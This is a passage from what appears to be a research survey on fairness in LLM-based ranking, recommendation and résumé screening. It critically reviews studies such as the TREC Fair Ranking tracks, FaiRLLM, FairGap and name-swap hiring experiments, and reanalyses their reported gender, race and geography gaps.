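The organisers set the target distribution so that systems don't score well just by reproducing Wikipedia's own gaps. For gender, they average each group's share of the relevant articles with an equal share, and for geography, they average each region's share with its share of the world's population. If 20% of a project's relevant biographies are about women, the target for women is about 35% of the exposure given to biographies.

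The previous year's edition, described in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023), was simpler. It used labels for continents instead of smaller regions, and NIST's assessors judged relevance for the test queries. Participants knew that the organisers would score them on geography and on one undisclosed attribute, which turned out to be gender.

### Whole lists and pairs

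Wang and colleagues ran an early test on this data in 2024 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b, all now several generations old. For each of 44 queries from 2022 and 57 from 2021, they assembled 200 articles, some relevant and some taken from other queries. They gave the models only the titles, assuming the models had already learned Wikipedia's content in training. The models sorted each list using a sliding window of five articles and a step of one.

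In a second test, the models compared two articles at a time, one about a man and one about a woman. Either both were relevant or neither was. The table shows the gender results for relevant pairs with a neutral prompt. A ratio above 1 means the model favoured women.

| Model | Exposure ratio, whole list | Man first | Woman first | Missing pairs | Pairwise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.992 | 24% | 25% | 51% | 1.02 |
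| GPT-4 | 0.996 | 23% | 25% | 52% | 1.10 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.988 | 24% | 10% | 66% | 0.42 |
| Llama2-13b | 1.030 | 12% | 23% | 65% | 1.87 |

All four models are within 3% of parity when evaluated on whole lists. But when they are evaluated on pairs, Mistral ranks men first more than twice as often as women, and Llama2 ranks women first nearly twice as often as men.

Missing pairs are part of the explanation. One article must come first in every comparison, so the two percentages should add up to 100, but for GPT-3.5 they add up to 49. The missing half are probably pairs for which the model chose a different article when the order was swapped. Wang and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders. They don't say that they dropped contradictory answers, but when they discuss the same percentages after a fine-tuning trial, they seem to treat them as counts of consistent responses. Mistral's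 total on the location data reaches 67%, which rules out the possibility that they divided by twice the number of pairs, since no total could then exceed 50%. Refusals and garbled answers could also account for some of the missing pairs.

If all of the excluded pairs are flips, in which the model's choice changed when the two articles swapped positions, then each pair gave one first place to the man and one to the woman. Position therefore mattered more in most pairs than anything about the articles. Including these pairs changes the ratio of women's wins to men's from 0.42 to 0.76 for Mistral and from 1.87 to 1.24 for Llama2, and lowers GPT-4's to 1.05. Mistral still favors men, who win 57% of its comparisons. The original ratios cover only the minority of pairs on which a model had a stable preference, so they exaggerate how often gender would decide the order in practice.

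The whole-list test has the opposite fault. Suppose a list has 100 men and 100 women. Placing every man above every woman lowers the exposure ratio only to 0.66, because the logarithmic weights give the lower positions a large share of the total exposure. If the top ten are all men and the rest of the list is evenly mixed, the ratio is 0.84, which looks mild even though the first page has no women. If half of the searches produce this ranking and the other half produce the reverse, the average ratio is 1.01, close to parity.

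Long lists can't hide everything, though. Six men and four women in every top ten would give about 0.97, which is further from parity than the result for any of the three models with ratios below 1. So the figures leave little room for a strong bias at the top that runs the same way in every search. (The real lists probably had fewer women than men. One of the conventional rankers in the study, MonoT5, reached a ratio of 1.94 with a different prompt, and an evenly split list can't exceed 1.51 on this formula.)

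The sliding window also limits how much a model can reorder the list. With a window of five and a step of one, an article can climb to the top but cannot fall more than four places. Since each place one article gains is lost by another, most of the list must stay near its starting order. A fairly balanced starting order would then give almost any model a ratio close to 1. This would also explain why the four models' precision at 20 was nearly identical, between 0.122 and 0.126, although GPT-4 was much stronger than Llama2.

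Wang and colleagues tried other window settings with Mistral and saw no significant difference. But the ratio ranged from 0.963, with a window of twenty and a step of ten, to 0.988 with the setting they chose. That range is more than half as wide as the range across the four models, and every figure comes from a single run.

For gender, the results of the two tests differ more in the size of the bias than in its direction. Both tests put the models in the same order, from Mistral through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to Llama2. For location, the direction differs too. On the 2022 data, all four models slightly favoured Europeans when ranking whole lists, with ratios from 0.93 to 0.96. Three of the four favoured non-Europeans in relevant pairs, and three favoured Europeans in irrelevant pairs. Llama2's ratio was 1.51 for relevant pairs and 0.67 for irrelevant ones.

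Irrelevant pairs also produced the largest gender ratio, 3.16 for Llama2. When neither article answers the query, the model has little other basis for ranking them, so a weak association with gender may decide the order. However, Mistral's preference for men almost vanished in irrelevant pairs, so this can't be a general rule. Wang and colleagues' results are good evidence that some models in 2024 had gender preferences, which differed between models. They don't support a general claim that LLMs rank women lower or higher.

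### When the prompt mentions the searcher

In Wang and colleagues' whole-list test, describing the coordinators in the prompt as female raised the exposure ratio to 1.26 with GPT-4 and 1.49 with Mistral. Describing them as male lowered it to about 0.95 and 0.94. The ratio changed more with MonoT5, rising to 1.94 with the female description and falling to 0.78 with the male one. MonoT5 scores each article separately, so it has no window limiting how far its rankings can change.

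GPT-4's precision at 20 also differed, at 0.176 for female coordinators and 0.108 for male ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as better service for women. But the relevant articles in the lists may have been disproportionately about women. In that case, any ranker that moved women up in response to the word "female" would score higher, whoever was searching. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how many relevant articles about men and about women each list contained.

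### Rerankers that reason

Newer rerankers can write out a chain of reasoning before they judge an article. This might help them detect a lopsided list, or it might give them more opportunity to generate justifications for a stereotype. Samuel and colleagues used the 2022 TREC data to compare three reasoning models (Rank1, Qwen3-Reranker and ReasonRank) with three that don't reason (MonoT5, RankZephyr and RankLLaMA).

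Each model reordered 500 articles from several first-stage systems. These included BM25, an embedding model, and a combination of the two. BM25 used either the original keywords or the keywords rewritten as a phrase, so that "Sailing, ocean, sailboat, paddle" became "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats". An "oracle" list, built from the relevance labels, tested the case where nearly every candidate near the top is already relevant.

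After reranking, relevance (nDCG@10) ranged from 0.27 for RankLLaMA with keywords to 1.00 for MonoT5 and ReasonRank with the oracle list. Fairness in the top ten (AWRF) stayed between 0.333 and 0.353 throughout. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness.

Samuel and colleagues support this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference between two systems larger than a chosen tolerance. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it may find no difference simply for lack of data. With a tolerance of 0.05, they found every reranker's AWRF equivalent to that of the list it started from.

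The highest and lowest scores after reranking are only 0.020 apart, and the test's tolerance is two and a half times that, so even the fairest and least fair results in the study could count as equivalent. The test rules out large changes in overall AWRF, but it can't show that small ones are meaningless. It also compares each reranker with its input rather than comparing reasoning models with the others, so the conclusion about reasoning depends mostly on the scores looking alike.

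Overall AWRF may also be too insensitive to detect a gender effect. The 2022 edition combines eight attributes, including the article's age, its popularity and the first letter of its title. The geography of the subject and the geography of the sources have 21 categories each, occupation has 33 and gender has 4. Combining the categories of all eight attributes produces more than 11 million groups. Replacing a man's article with a woman's in the top ten moves some exposure from one tiny group to another and leaves the list about as far from the target as before.

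In the official TREC results for 2021, which covered only gender and location and used lists of 1,000 articles, the competing systems' AWRF ranged from 0.62 to 0.83. In 2022, with all eight attributes and lists of 500, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.52.

Samuel and colleagues publish a separate score for each attribute, multiplied by nDCG. Dividing the gender score by each model's average nDCG gives a rough AWRF for gender alone. On the oracle list, this was about 0.98 before reranking. Afterwards it was 0.90 for MonoT5, 0.93 for RankZephyr and ReasonRank, 0.94 for Rank1, 0.97 for Qwen3-Reranker and 0.98 for RankLLaMA. This spread of 0.08 exceeds the tolerance and is about four times the spread in the overall score. Reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap, so there is still no sign that reasoning makes much difference, but reranking does change fairness on this measure.

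Even this change may have little to do with preferring men to women, because "unknown" is one of the gender categories. For the sailing query, the oracle's top ten includes five people, while Rank1's list has articles such as "Boating", "Sailboat" and "Puffer (dinghy)", and no biographies. Those articles suit a request for an overview of sailing, but they lower the gender score because they replace people of every gender. Comparing men's and women's exposure among the biographies alone would separate any preference for men from the effect of leaving out biographies.

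### Why geography scored lowest

All six rerankers did worst on the geography of the article's subject. With the oracle list as input, their scores after multiplying by nDCG were between 0.72 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 to 0.94 for gender. Samuel and colleagues' main explanation is that articles often don't state a location, so a model given only the text can't account for it. They add that some regions are under-represented even among highly relevant articles.

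The target probably also lowers the geography score. The oracle list scored only 0.76 on subject geography before any reranking, compared with 0.87 on gender. The number of categories can't fully explain this, because occupation has more categories than geography and the oracle list scored 0.85 on it. The occupation target follows the relevant articles, so a list chosen for relevance tends to match it. But half of the geography target follows the world's population, so if a project's articles are mostly about Europe and North America, even a ranking that perfectly samples what volunteers have tagged will miss the target. Some of the low score therefore reflects Wikipedia's coverage, and changing the reranker won't fix that.

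### Gendered wording in search results

The TREC labels record who an article is about but not how it is written. They also cover only documents about identifiable people or places. A search for "symptoms of depression" might return passages that describe every patient as "he", and the labels would not show this.

Navid Rekabsaz and Markus Schedl's average rank bias (ARB) counts gendered terms from a fixed list, such as "he", "she" and "mother", to score how male or female each document is, then averages the scores over the ranks. A later measure, NFaiRR, gives each document a neutrality score from 0 to 1, weights documents near the top more heavily, and divides the result by the best one possible with the available candidates. The division avoids penalizing a ranker when a collection contains few neutral passages.

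Word counts are quick to compute and easy to check, but they don't account for grammar. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about a nine-year-old patient whose mother has trouble managing his hair. The passage contains "his mother" and "her", so the male and female words balance and NFaiRR rates it as fully neutral. The patient is a boy, and Mousavian and colleagues count the passage as biased towards men.

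Their alternative is to have an LLM label each passage male, female or neutral. They tested five models on two sets of passages. The first, Grep-BiasIR, has 708 documents written or selected around gender stereotypes about careers, child care, appearance and similar subjects. For the second, they retrieved 893 passages from MS MARCO, a standard web collection, and had crowdworkers label them.

On Grep-BiasIR, the LLMs were much more accurate than the neutrality score, which is based on word counts. GPT-4o's best accuracy was 91%, compared with 57% for the neutrality score. The gap was only four percentage points on the real passages, where the best LLM, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached 82% and the neutrality score reached 78%. Labelling every real passage neutral would have scored 71%. These accuracy figures understate the LLMs' lead because the LLMs chose between three labels, while the neutrality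 score only separates neutral from gendered.

The results are similar under Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. On the real passages, kappa with human judgments was 0.39 for word counts and 0.57 for the best LLM. But the result depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 when it explained its answers and 0.23 when it was given three worked examples, well below that of the word counts. Mousavian and colleagues compare the word counts with the best of several models and prompts on each set, which favours the LLMs. Someone who had to choose a prompt in advance might get worse results.

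LLMs used as detectors can also be biased. On passages with gender stereotypes, Mixtral correctly identified the target in 76% of those about men and 63% of those about women. GPT-4o had a smaller gap in the opposite direction, at 87% for men and 92% for women. A detector that misses more of one group's passages will create a false gap in measured exposure or hide a real one.

A more basic problem is that the labels confuse a passage's subject with bias. The prompt asks whether a passage is biased, but it tells the model to consider how often gendered words occur and to choose "neutral" for passages that don't focus on any particular gender. A factual passage about a boy's haircut focuses on a boy without being unfair to girls. Word counts have the same problem. A better model can't fully solve it, because the crowdworkers had similar instructions and agreed with each other only moderately,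 with a kappa of 0.58.

Mousavian and colleagues turn the labels into a measure of ranked lists called class-wise weighted exposure (CWEx):

CWEx = α × neutral exposure − (1 − α) × |male exposure − female exposure|

Each exposure is a share of the total, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much neutral passages matter. If every passage is neutral, the score is α, the maximum. If half of the exposure goes to male passages and half to female ones, the score is 0. A balanced list of stories about men and women therefore scores lower than a list that mentions nobody. This scoring makes sense for a question about depression but not for one about famous scientists.

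One test applied CWEx to BM25 and three small rerankers. None of these is an LLM of the kind this report mainly covers, so the results are weak evidence of how LLMs rank. The test used 20 queries from each of two MS MARCO query sets, along with the human labels. On the general queries, a BERT reranker scored −0.092 with α at 0.2 and 0.165 with α at 0.5. These scores imply that neutral passages got about 59% of the exposure in its rankings, compared with 48% for BM25, and that the average gap between male and female exposure was about 0.26.

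Mousavian and colleagues list BERT's gap as 0.009. This looks almost perfectly balanced, probably because they averaged the gaps with their signs, so opposite gaps cancelled out. BM25's gap is likewise listed as 0.035, although its average gap is about 0.29 when sign is ignored. The reranker returned fewer gendered passages and more relevant ones than BM25, but a typical search was still far from balanced.

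## Experiments that change a user's attribute in a recommender

Most experiments with LLM recommenders concern user-side fairness, whereas tests of document ranking mostly concern item-side fairness. Researchers give a model a record of what someone has watched or read, add the sentence "The user is a woman" and ask for recommendations. They then change "woman" to "man", keep the rest of the prompt the same and compare the two lists. This comparison doesn't by itself show how much of any difference is ordinary variation, or whether either user got a worse list.

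### Early results from ChatGPT

FaiRLLM, the 2023 benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, used an early and simpler form of this design. Its simulated users had no viewing history. Each named a favourite singer or director and asked ChatGPT for 20 songs or films, first as a "fan" and then as, for example, a "female fan". The benchmark covers 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes, including gender, race, age and religion.

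Film lists changed much more than song lists. For films, the average Jaccard similarity to the neutral list was 0.55 for one gender and 0.46 for the other, so about six or seven of the 20 films differed. For songs, the figures were 0.78 and 0.76, so two or three songs differed. The widest gap between groups was for race in films, where similarity measured by PRAG ranged from 0.41 to 0.63. Among the continents, the lists for African users differed most from the neutral lists.

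Adding a label of any kind probably causes some of this change. Labels for the fan's physique, which has no obvious connection with taste in films, gave Jaccard similarities of 0.53 and 0.54, close to the higher of the two gender figures. The difference between the two gender prompts is better evidence of an effect of gender, because both contain an added word.

### Names instead of labels

Few people state their gender when they ask for recommendations, but a platform usually has their name and email address and may put them in the prompt. In *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether such details have the same effect as an explicit label. They took real histories of news clicks and job applications, and asked several versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 to rank new articles or jobs for each person. Some prompts described the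 person with a label such as "male", and others used one of about 2,100 popular first names from around the world.

The rankings followed some stereotypes. Men's names led to more political news and more service jobs, while women's names led to more medical jobs and more news about life, health and art. Names associated with Black people led to more service jobs and fewer jobs in education. When the researchers used university email addresses instead of names, the news rankings differed similarly by continent.

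Xu and colleagues also knew which articles and jobs each person had chosen, so they could measure ranking quality. They calculated nDCG for each group of names and averaged the groups' distances from the mean. This average distance was two to four times as large with names as with explicit labels for gender and race, and about the same for continent.

They attribute this to models inferring the attribute from the name. A simple classifier could tell whether the name was a man's or a woman's with 92% accuracy from the jobs Llama 2 recommended, and only 55% accuracy from ChatGPT's, barely better than guessing. But inference alone can't explain why a name would affect recommendations more than stating the gender directly. Names also suggest age, class and nationality, and a model may have learned to discount explicit labels.

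Chance could also contribute, because the gap has no sign and random variation therefore always pushes it above zero. Using hundreds of different names adds variation that a single word like "male" doesn't, and the researchers also left some randomness in the models' output. Splitting the men's names into two random halves and measuring the gap between them would show how much of the effect is noise.

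The absolute size of the gaps is unclear too. For continent, the paper reports values of 0.71 for news and 0.80 for jobs. But with five groups and nDCG between 0 and 1, the formula can't give more than 0.48. The table probably uses a different scale, so the ratios between the values are more informative than the values themselves.

In a simulation of repeated use, the model ranked articles, the user clicked the first one, and that click became the history for the next round. The news recommended for men's and women's names became more different over the rounds. But men gradually got more art news than women, the opposite of the pattern in the first test. The simulation supports the idea that small differences can grow, but not that they grow in the direction of the original stereotypes.

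### Six models and three domains

Lu and colleagues built a larger benchmark, FairGap, from records of books on Goodreads, films on MovieLens and games on Steam. Each prompt lists up to 20 items that the user liked, summarises their favourite genres and asks for ten recommendations. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in one sentence, which describes the user as a woman or a man, a person in their 20s or 50s, or a white or Black person. A program checks that everything else is identical.

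The benchmark covers six open-weight (downloadable) models: Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-8B, Dolphin-34B and two sizes of Qwen. The models always pick the most probable next token instead of sampling at random. The results may not apply to the leading commercial models, which the study didn't include.

For each user, the researchers compare the two lists with rank-biased overlap:

output shift = 1 − RBO@10(list A, list B)

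The parameter p is 0.9. Scores should run from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. The formula printed in the paper would give identical lists 0.35, but some reported averages are as low as 0.07, so the researchers must have rescaled it.

The output shift depends heavily on the first few places. If the rescaling divides by the maximum possible score, putting a new film first in a list of ten and moving the original top nine down one place gives a shift of 0.36. Reversing the order of the same ten films gives 0.75, and replacing the last five with new ones gives only 0.13. A large shift can therefore come from different recommendations or from the same ones in a different order.

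The table shows the average output shift across the six models.

| Domain | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Books | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Games | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Of the 54 combinations of model, domain and attribute, 48 have a shift between 0.40 and 0.98. The largest shift is Mistral's for race in film recommendations, where the lists for white and Black users have almost nothing in common.

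On average, race has the largest effect for films and books and the smallest for games, though the pattern for films and books varies across models. Race produced the largest shift in six of the twelve combinations of model and domain, none of them involving games. Age or gender produced the largest shift in the other six.

The wording of an attribute also affects the size of the shift. For Llama on films, describing the user as "in their 20s" or "in their 50s" gave a shift of 0.62, while "a 25-year-old" or "a 55-year-old" gave 0.47. That difference is about as large as the difference between gender and age in the film results, so comparisons between attributes may partly reflect how the researchers phrased each one.

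### Changes inside the model

FairGap also measures how much the changed word affects the model's internal processing. Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Lu and colleagues take the hidden state at the end of the prompt, when the model has processed both the history and the description of the user. They do this at four depths, from a quarter of the way through the model to the last layer, and compare the states from the two prompts:

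hidden shift = Σ (weight of layer) × (1 − cosine similarity at that layer)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The weights add up to 1 and are higher for layers where a simple classifier can identify the attribute more easily. The shifts are small, at most 0.070, for Mistral with race as the attribute and films as the items.

The researchers then check whether the users with the largest hidden shifts also have the largest output shifts. They use Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the users on the two measures and runs from −1 to 1. The paper describes the correlations as rarely above 0.22. Ten of the 54 are higher, but the highest is only 0.38, and the lowest is −0.15.

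Lu and colleagues conclude that testing only the output can miss a "silent" bias, in which the lists stay similar although the model's internal processing has changed a lot. They divide users into four categories, according to whether the output shift and the internal shift are each high or low. Under every method of division they report, some users have a low output shift and a high internal shift.

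This is weak evidence for a separate kind of bias. With the cut-offs at the median, 23% of users were in that category for Llama, gender and films, while two unrelated measures would put 25% there. The main method for choosing the cut-offs also rejects any that would leave a category empty, so every category will always contain some users.

The correlation also depends on which hidden state the researchers use. In the same test of Llama, it was 0.06 at the end of the prompt, 0.18 when they averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, and −0.24 at the words describing the user's gender. A model has to represent "woman" differently from "man" to process the sentence, so a shift in the hidden state is not by itself a sign of unfair treatment. The shift would be more worrying if it predicted biased recommendations, but the weak correlations give little sign of that. In the paper's steering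 trial, suppressing the gender signal made the lists less alike.

### Changing the training data

In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Oguducu (2026) studied whether the data used to train a recommender affects its sensitivity to gender and age. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the film histories of 4,995 MovieLens users, about 72% of them men, and restricted its answers to a catalogue of 3,883 films.

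One version of the training data took half of its examples from women, another took half from people aged 35 or over, and a third added questions and answers about the films' genres and plots. To measure quality, the researchers held back the last film each user had rated highly and checked whether it appeared among the model's ten recommendations. The hit rate is the share of users for whom it did.

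| Training data | Hit rate | Gender gap | Male/female overlap | Age gap | Younger/older overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.5% | 0.45 | 0.811 | 0.69 | 0.841 |
| Gender-balanced | 11.3% | 1.21 | 0.792 | – | – |
| Age-balanced | 12.4% | – | – | 0.38 | 0.847 |
| Film knowledge added | 12.2% | 0.10 | – | 0.32 | – |

The gaps are percentage-point differences in hit rate between the groups when the prompt doesn't mention gender or age. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the lists the same user gets under the two descriptions.

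Balancing the data by gender made every gender measure worse, while balancing it by age slightly improved most of the age measures. One possible reason is that the 1,375 women supplied half of the gender-balanced examples, an average of 36 each, compared with 14 for each man. The model may have seen many similar examples from the same women instead of a wider range of women's tastes. The two age groups were closer in size, so balancing them required less repetition.

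But the changes in the gaps are too small to support firm conclusions. With this number of women and men, and a hit rate of about 12%, the sampling error in the gender gap is roughly one percentage point. The gaps of 0.45, 1.21 and 0.10 could all reflect the same underlying difference, or none. The researchers also trained each version only once, so another run might give different results.

The format of the movie titles affected recommendation quality more than balancing did. MovieLens puts the article last, as in "Matrix, The". When Goksu and colleagues changed such titles to the usual form, "The Matrix", the hit rate was only 10.7%.

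### How much the lists would change anyway

Even an irrelevant edit to the prompt can change the list, so these experiments need to measure that effect as a baseline. For instance, researchers could describe the user as left-handed in one prompt and right-handed in the other. If this shifted the output by 0.40, a shift of 0.45 for gender would be weak evidence of gender bias.

Of these studies, the one by Goksu and colleagues comes closest to measuring this baseline. They asked for recommendations in five wordings, none of which mentioned gender or age, and compared the list from the first wording with each of the other four. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.749. Swapping "male" and "female" gave 0.811, so rewording the request changed the recommendations slightly more than changing the user's gender did.

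This is an imperfect control because the two figures come from models trained on different forms of the titles, and rewording a request changes more of the prompt than swapping one word. It still shows that a difference between the lists for women and men may be no larger than the model's ordinary variation.

The same problem appeared on a small scale in the FaiRLLM study when Zhang and colleagues wrote the prompts in Chinese. ChatGPT mixed Chinese and English film titles at random, which made its film lists less similar to the neutral list. The lists for African and Asian users still differed more from the neutral lists than those for American users did, so the differences between groups didn't depend entirely on the language.

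FairGap doesn't test an irrelevant attribute for comparison. But Lu and colleagues tried three prompt styles, and the lists for women and men differed in all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one template. Comparing the same user's lists across the three styles would also have shown how much wording alone changes the lists.

Still, sensitivity to wording can't explain all of FairGap's results. On games, changing the user's race shifted Qwen-7B's list by only 0.07 on average, so replacing one word in the description doesn't always change the list much. The model's larger shifts on games for gender (0.31) and age (0.51) are therefore more likely to be responses to those attributes. No other combination in the benchmark has such a low shift to compare with.

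### Whether a different list is a worse one

A list can change because the model is stereotyping the user or because it is personalising its recommendations. *CFaiRLLM* illustrates the difference with a hypothetical user who likes comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. Telling the model that the user is female changes most of the list, but as many films match her preferences as in the neutral list, which is made without sensitive attributes. Telling it that she is a female teenager produces a list closer to the neutral one, but none of the films match her preferences. A test based on similarity to the neutral list would fail the first list and pass the second, although only the second is worse for her.

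In the paper's experiments with films and music, the gaps were larger for combinations of attributes, such as gender and age, than for single attributes, especially in music.

FaiRLLM can't show a loss of quality, because its simulated users have no preferences beyond a favourite singer or director. FairGap checks how well the recommendations match the genres in the user's history. The average difference between the two prompts in a pair ranges from 0.03 to 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, Lu and colleagues ignore the direction of each difference, so the figures don't show whether women or men got the better match. Xu and colleagues' gaps in nDCG suggest that some names lead to worse rankings than others, but they don't show which group gets the worse rankings either.

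Deldjoo does keep the direction of the change. His study gave ChatGPT the histories of 80 film viewers and 80 music listeners, then compared how much the hit rate (the share of recommended items that the user is known to like) changed for each gender or age group when the prompt stated that attribute. Only one of 36 tests found a statistically significant difference between groups, and about two would do so by chance at the usual threshold. These results are no evidence that stating an attribute harms one group more than another, but 80 users are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

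Deldjoo found larger differences when the prompt mentioned neither gender nor age. With histories sampled at random and one worked example in the prompt, the hit rate was 0.23 for women and 0.14 for men. With histories that favoured recent and frequent choices and no worked example, it was 0.17 for women and 0.26 for men. Which group did better therefore depended on how the system summarised people's histories.

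The paper calls these differences significant, but it seems to have run its tests on 1,000 resampled averages, which can make a small difference look far more certain than data from 80 users can justify. If the differences are real, they matter more in practice than the effect of a label, because they would affect people who never mention their gender. A test that only swaps "woman" and "man" would miss them.

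Equal hit rates wouldn't rule out harm either. Suppose a model recommends more medical jobs to women and more engineering jobs to men, and both groups apply for what they see. A test based on those applications will rate the recommendations as good because they match what people applied for, even if some women would have wanted engineering jobs that they never saw.

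## Experiments that change only the name on a job application

Hiring experiments usually put different names on the same résumé. Researchers took this method from economists, who had used it to test employers. It varies the people on the list, whereas the recommender experiments vary how a prompt describes the person who receives the list.

### Field experiments with employers

In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some with distinctively White names and others with distinctively Black names. Résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 points, also in favour of White names.

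An employer who receives the same résumé under two names will probably notice, so field experiments compare averages over many different applications. A language model has no memory of the previous prompt. Researchers can therefore submit each résumé under both names and count how many decisions change.

### Yes or no from fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan adapted Kline, Rose and Walters's design. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 entry-level US job postings, giving 24,024 pairs for comparing Black and White names. They also gave each applicant both a man's and a woman's name, which made 48,048 pairs for comparing genders.

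Each prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer one applicant a phone interview. The researchers set the temperature to zero and switched off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning. The prompt gave the employer, job title, location and date of the posting, but no list of requirements, so the models had little information for judging an applicant's fit.

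In the table, a positive gap favours White or male names, and brackets mark gaps that could be due to chance. The last column shows the share of gender pairs in which the man and the woman got different answers.

| Model | Year | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | (−0.35) | −5.80 | 10.5% |
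| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | (−0.16) | −0.53 | 4.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | −0.37 | (−0.03) | 7.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | (−0.16) | −0.68 | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 10.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | −0.40 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
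| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) | 7.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.7% |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names and men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Of the 12 later models also tested for gender, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Three of the smallest gaps (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

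The evidence for a reversal between generations depends on a single old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which may have been unusual for its time. The evidence that later models rarely favour men is much stronger, because it covers models from seven developers. The gender gaps may also be shrinking, since they are within 0.7 points of zero for all four models from 2026.

Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is larger than the 1.6 percentage points in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. But the model answered yes for 91% of applicants, so applicants with White names got a yes only about 2% more often than those with Black names. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called applicants with White names back 50% more often.

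The impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the other's, also depends on how many applicants the model accepts. With GPT-3.5-turbo, women's selection rate was 0.98 times men's. Claude 3 Haiku accepted far fewer applicants, about 28% of women and 22% of men, so men's rate was 0.79 times women's, just below the four-fifths threshold.

Names can change a model's answers even when the gap between men and women is zero. Gemini-2.5-flash gave the man and the woman different answers in 7.8% of pairs, a higher share than for GPT-3.5-turbo. It favoured the man in 1,873 of these pairs and the woman in 1,886, so the differences almost exactly cancelled out. The study has no pairs with two men's names or two women's names, so it can't show how many of these differences were due to gender.

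GPT-oss-120b's answer was yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the applicants were similar. This difference is unexplained, but something other than the names probably changed between the runs, which is a reason to give the smallest gaps little weight.

### From a score to a place on the shortlist

A company with hundreds of applicants for one job needs a ranking, and a small bias can matter more in a ranking than in a yes/no decision. Suppose a model's scores for men and women follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the women's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower, a gap that researchers usually call negligible. The company interviews everyone above a cut-off.

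| Men above the cut-off | Women above the cut-off | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 |

The gap in scores is the same in every row. The ratio falls because the curve thins out quickly far from the average, so a small shift removes a larger share of the few people still above the cut-off.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the yes/no results could mean for a ranking. Suppose GPT-3.5-turbo accepted every applicant whose score passed some threshold. Its acceptance rates of about 92% for men and 90% for women would then imply a score gap of 0.12 standard deviations. If a company ranked applicants by that score and set the cut-off to admit 1% of the men, the women's impact ratio would be about 0.73, compared with 0.98 for the yes/no decisions. For Claude 3 Haiku, the implied gap is 0.18 standard deviations in women's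 favor, and if the cut-off admitted 1% of the women, the men's ratio would be about 0.61.

These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve even far from the average, which LLM scores may not do. A model that rates applicants from 1 to 10 gives many of them the same rating, so who advances then depends on how the company breaks ties.

Equal averages don't guarantee equal rankings either. *JobFair*, a framework for testing gender bias in hiring, distinguishes level bias (a difference in average outcomes) from spread bias (a difference in how much outcomes vary). Suppose men and women have the same average score, but the men's standard deviation is 10% larger. A cut-off that admits half of the men also admits half of the women, but one that admits 1% of the men admits only about 0.5% of the women.

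### Rankings by embedding models

Some hiring systems rank applicants by how closely an embedding model matches each résumé to the job advert, rather than asking a model for a decision. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested this method by adding names to résumés, ranking all the versions together and checking whether each group had its share of the top places. The models favoured White names, and Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases.

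These percentages show how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to four newer embedding models. When they tested each job advert separately, 3.7% of the top lists were significantly uneven. When they combined the adverts for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.7%, mainly because larger samples make the same imbalance easier to detect.

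For a more direct measure, Seshadri and colleagues also took the résumés that a model ranked in the top five for a job, changed the first name to one associated with another gender or race, and counted how many dropped out of the top five. On average, 46% did. Even with a shortlist of 100, more than 12% dropped out for every model.

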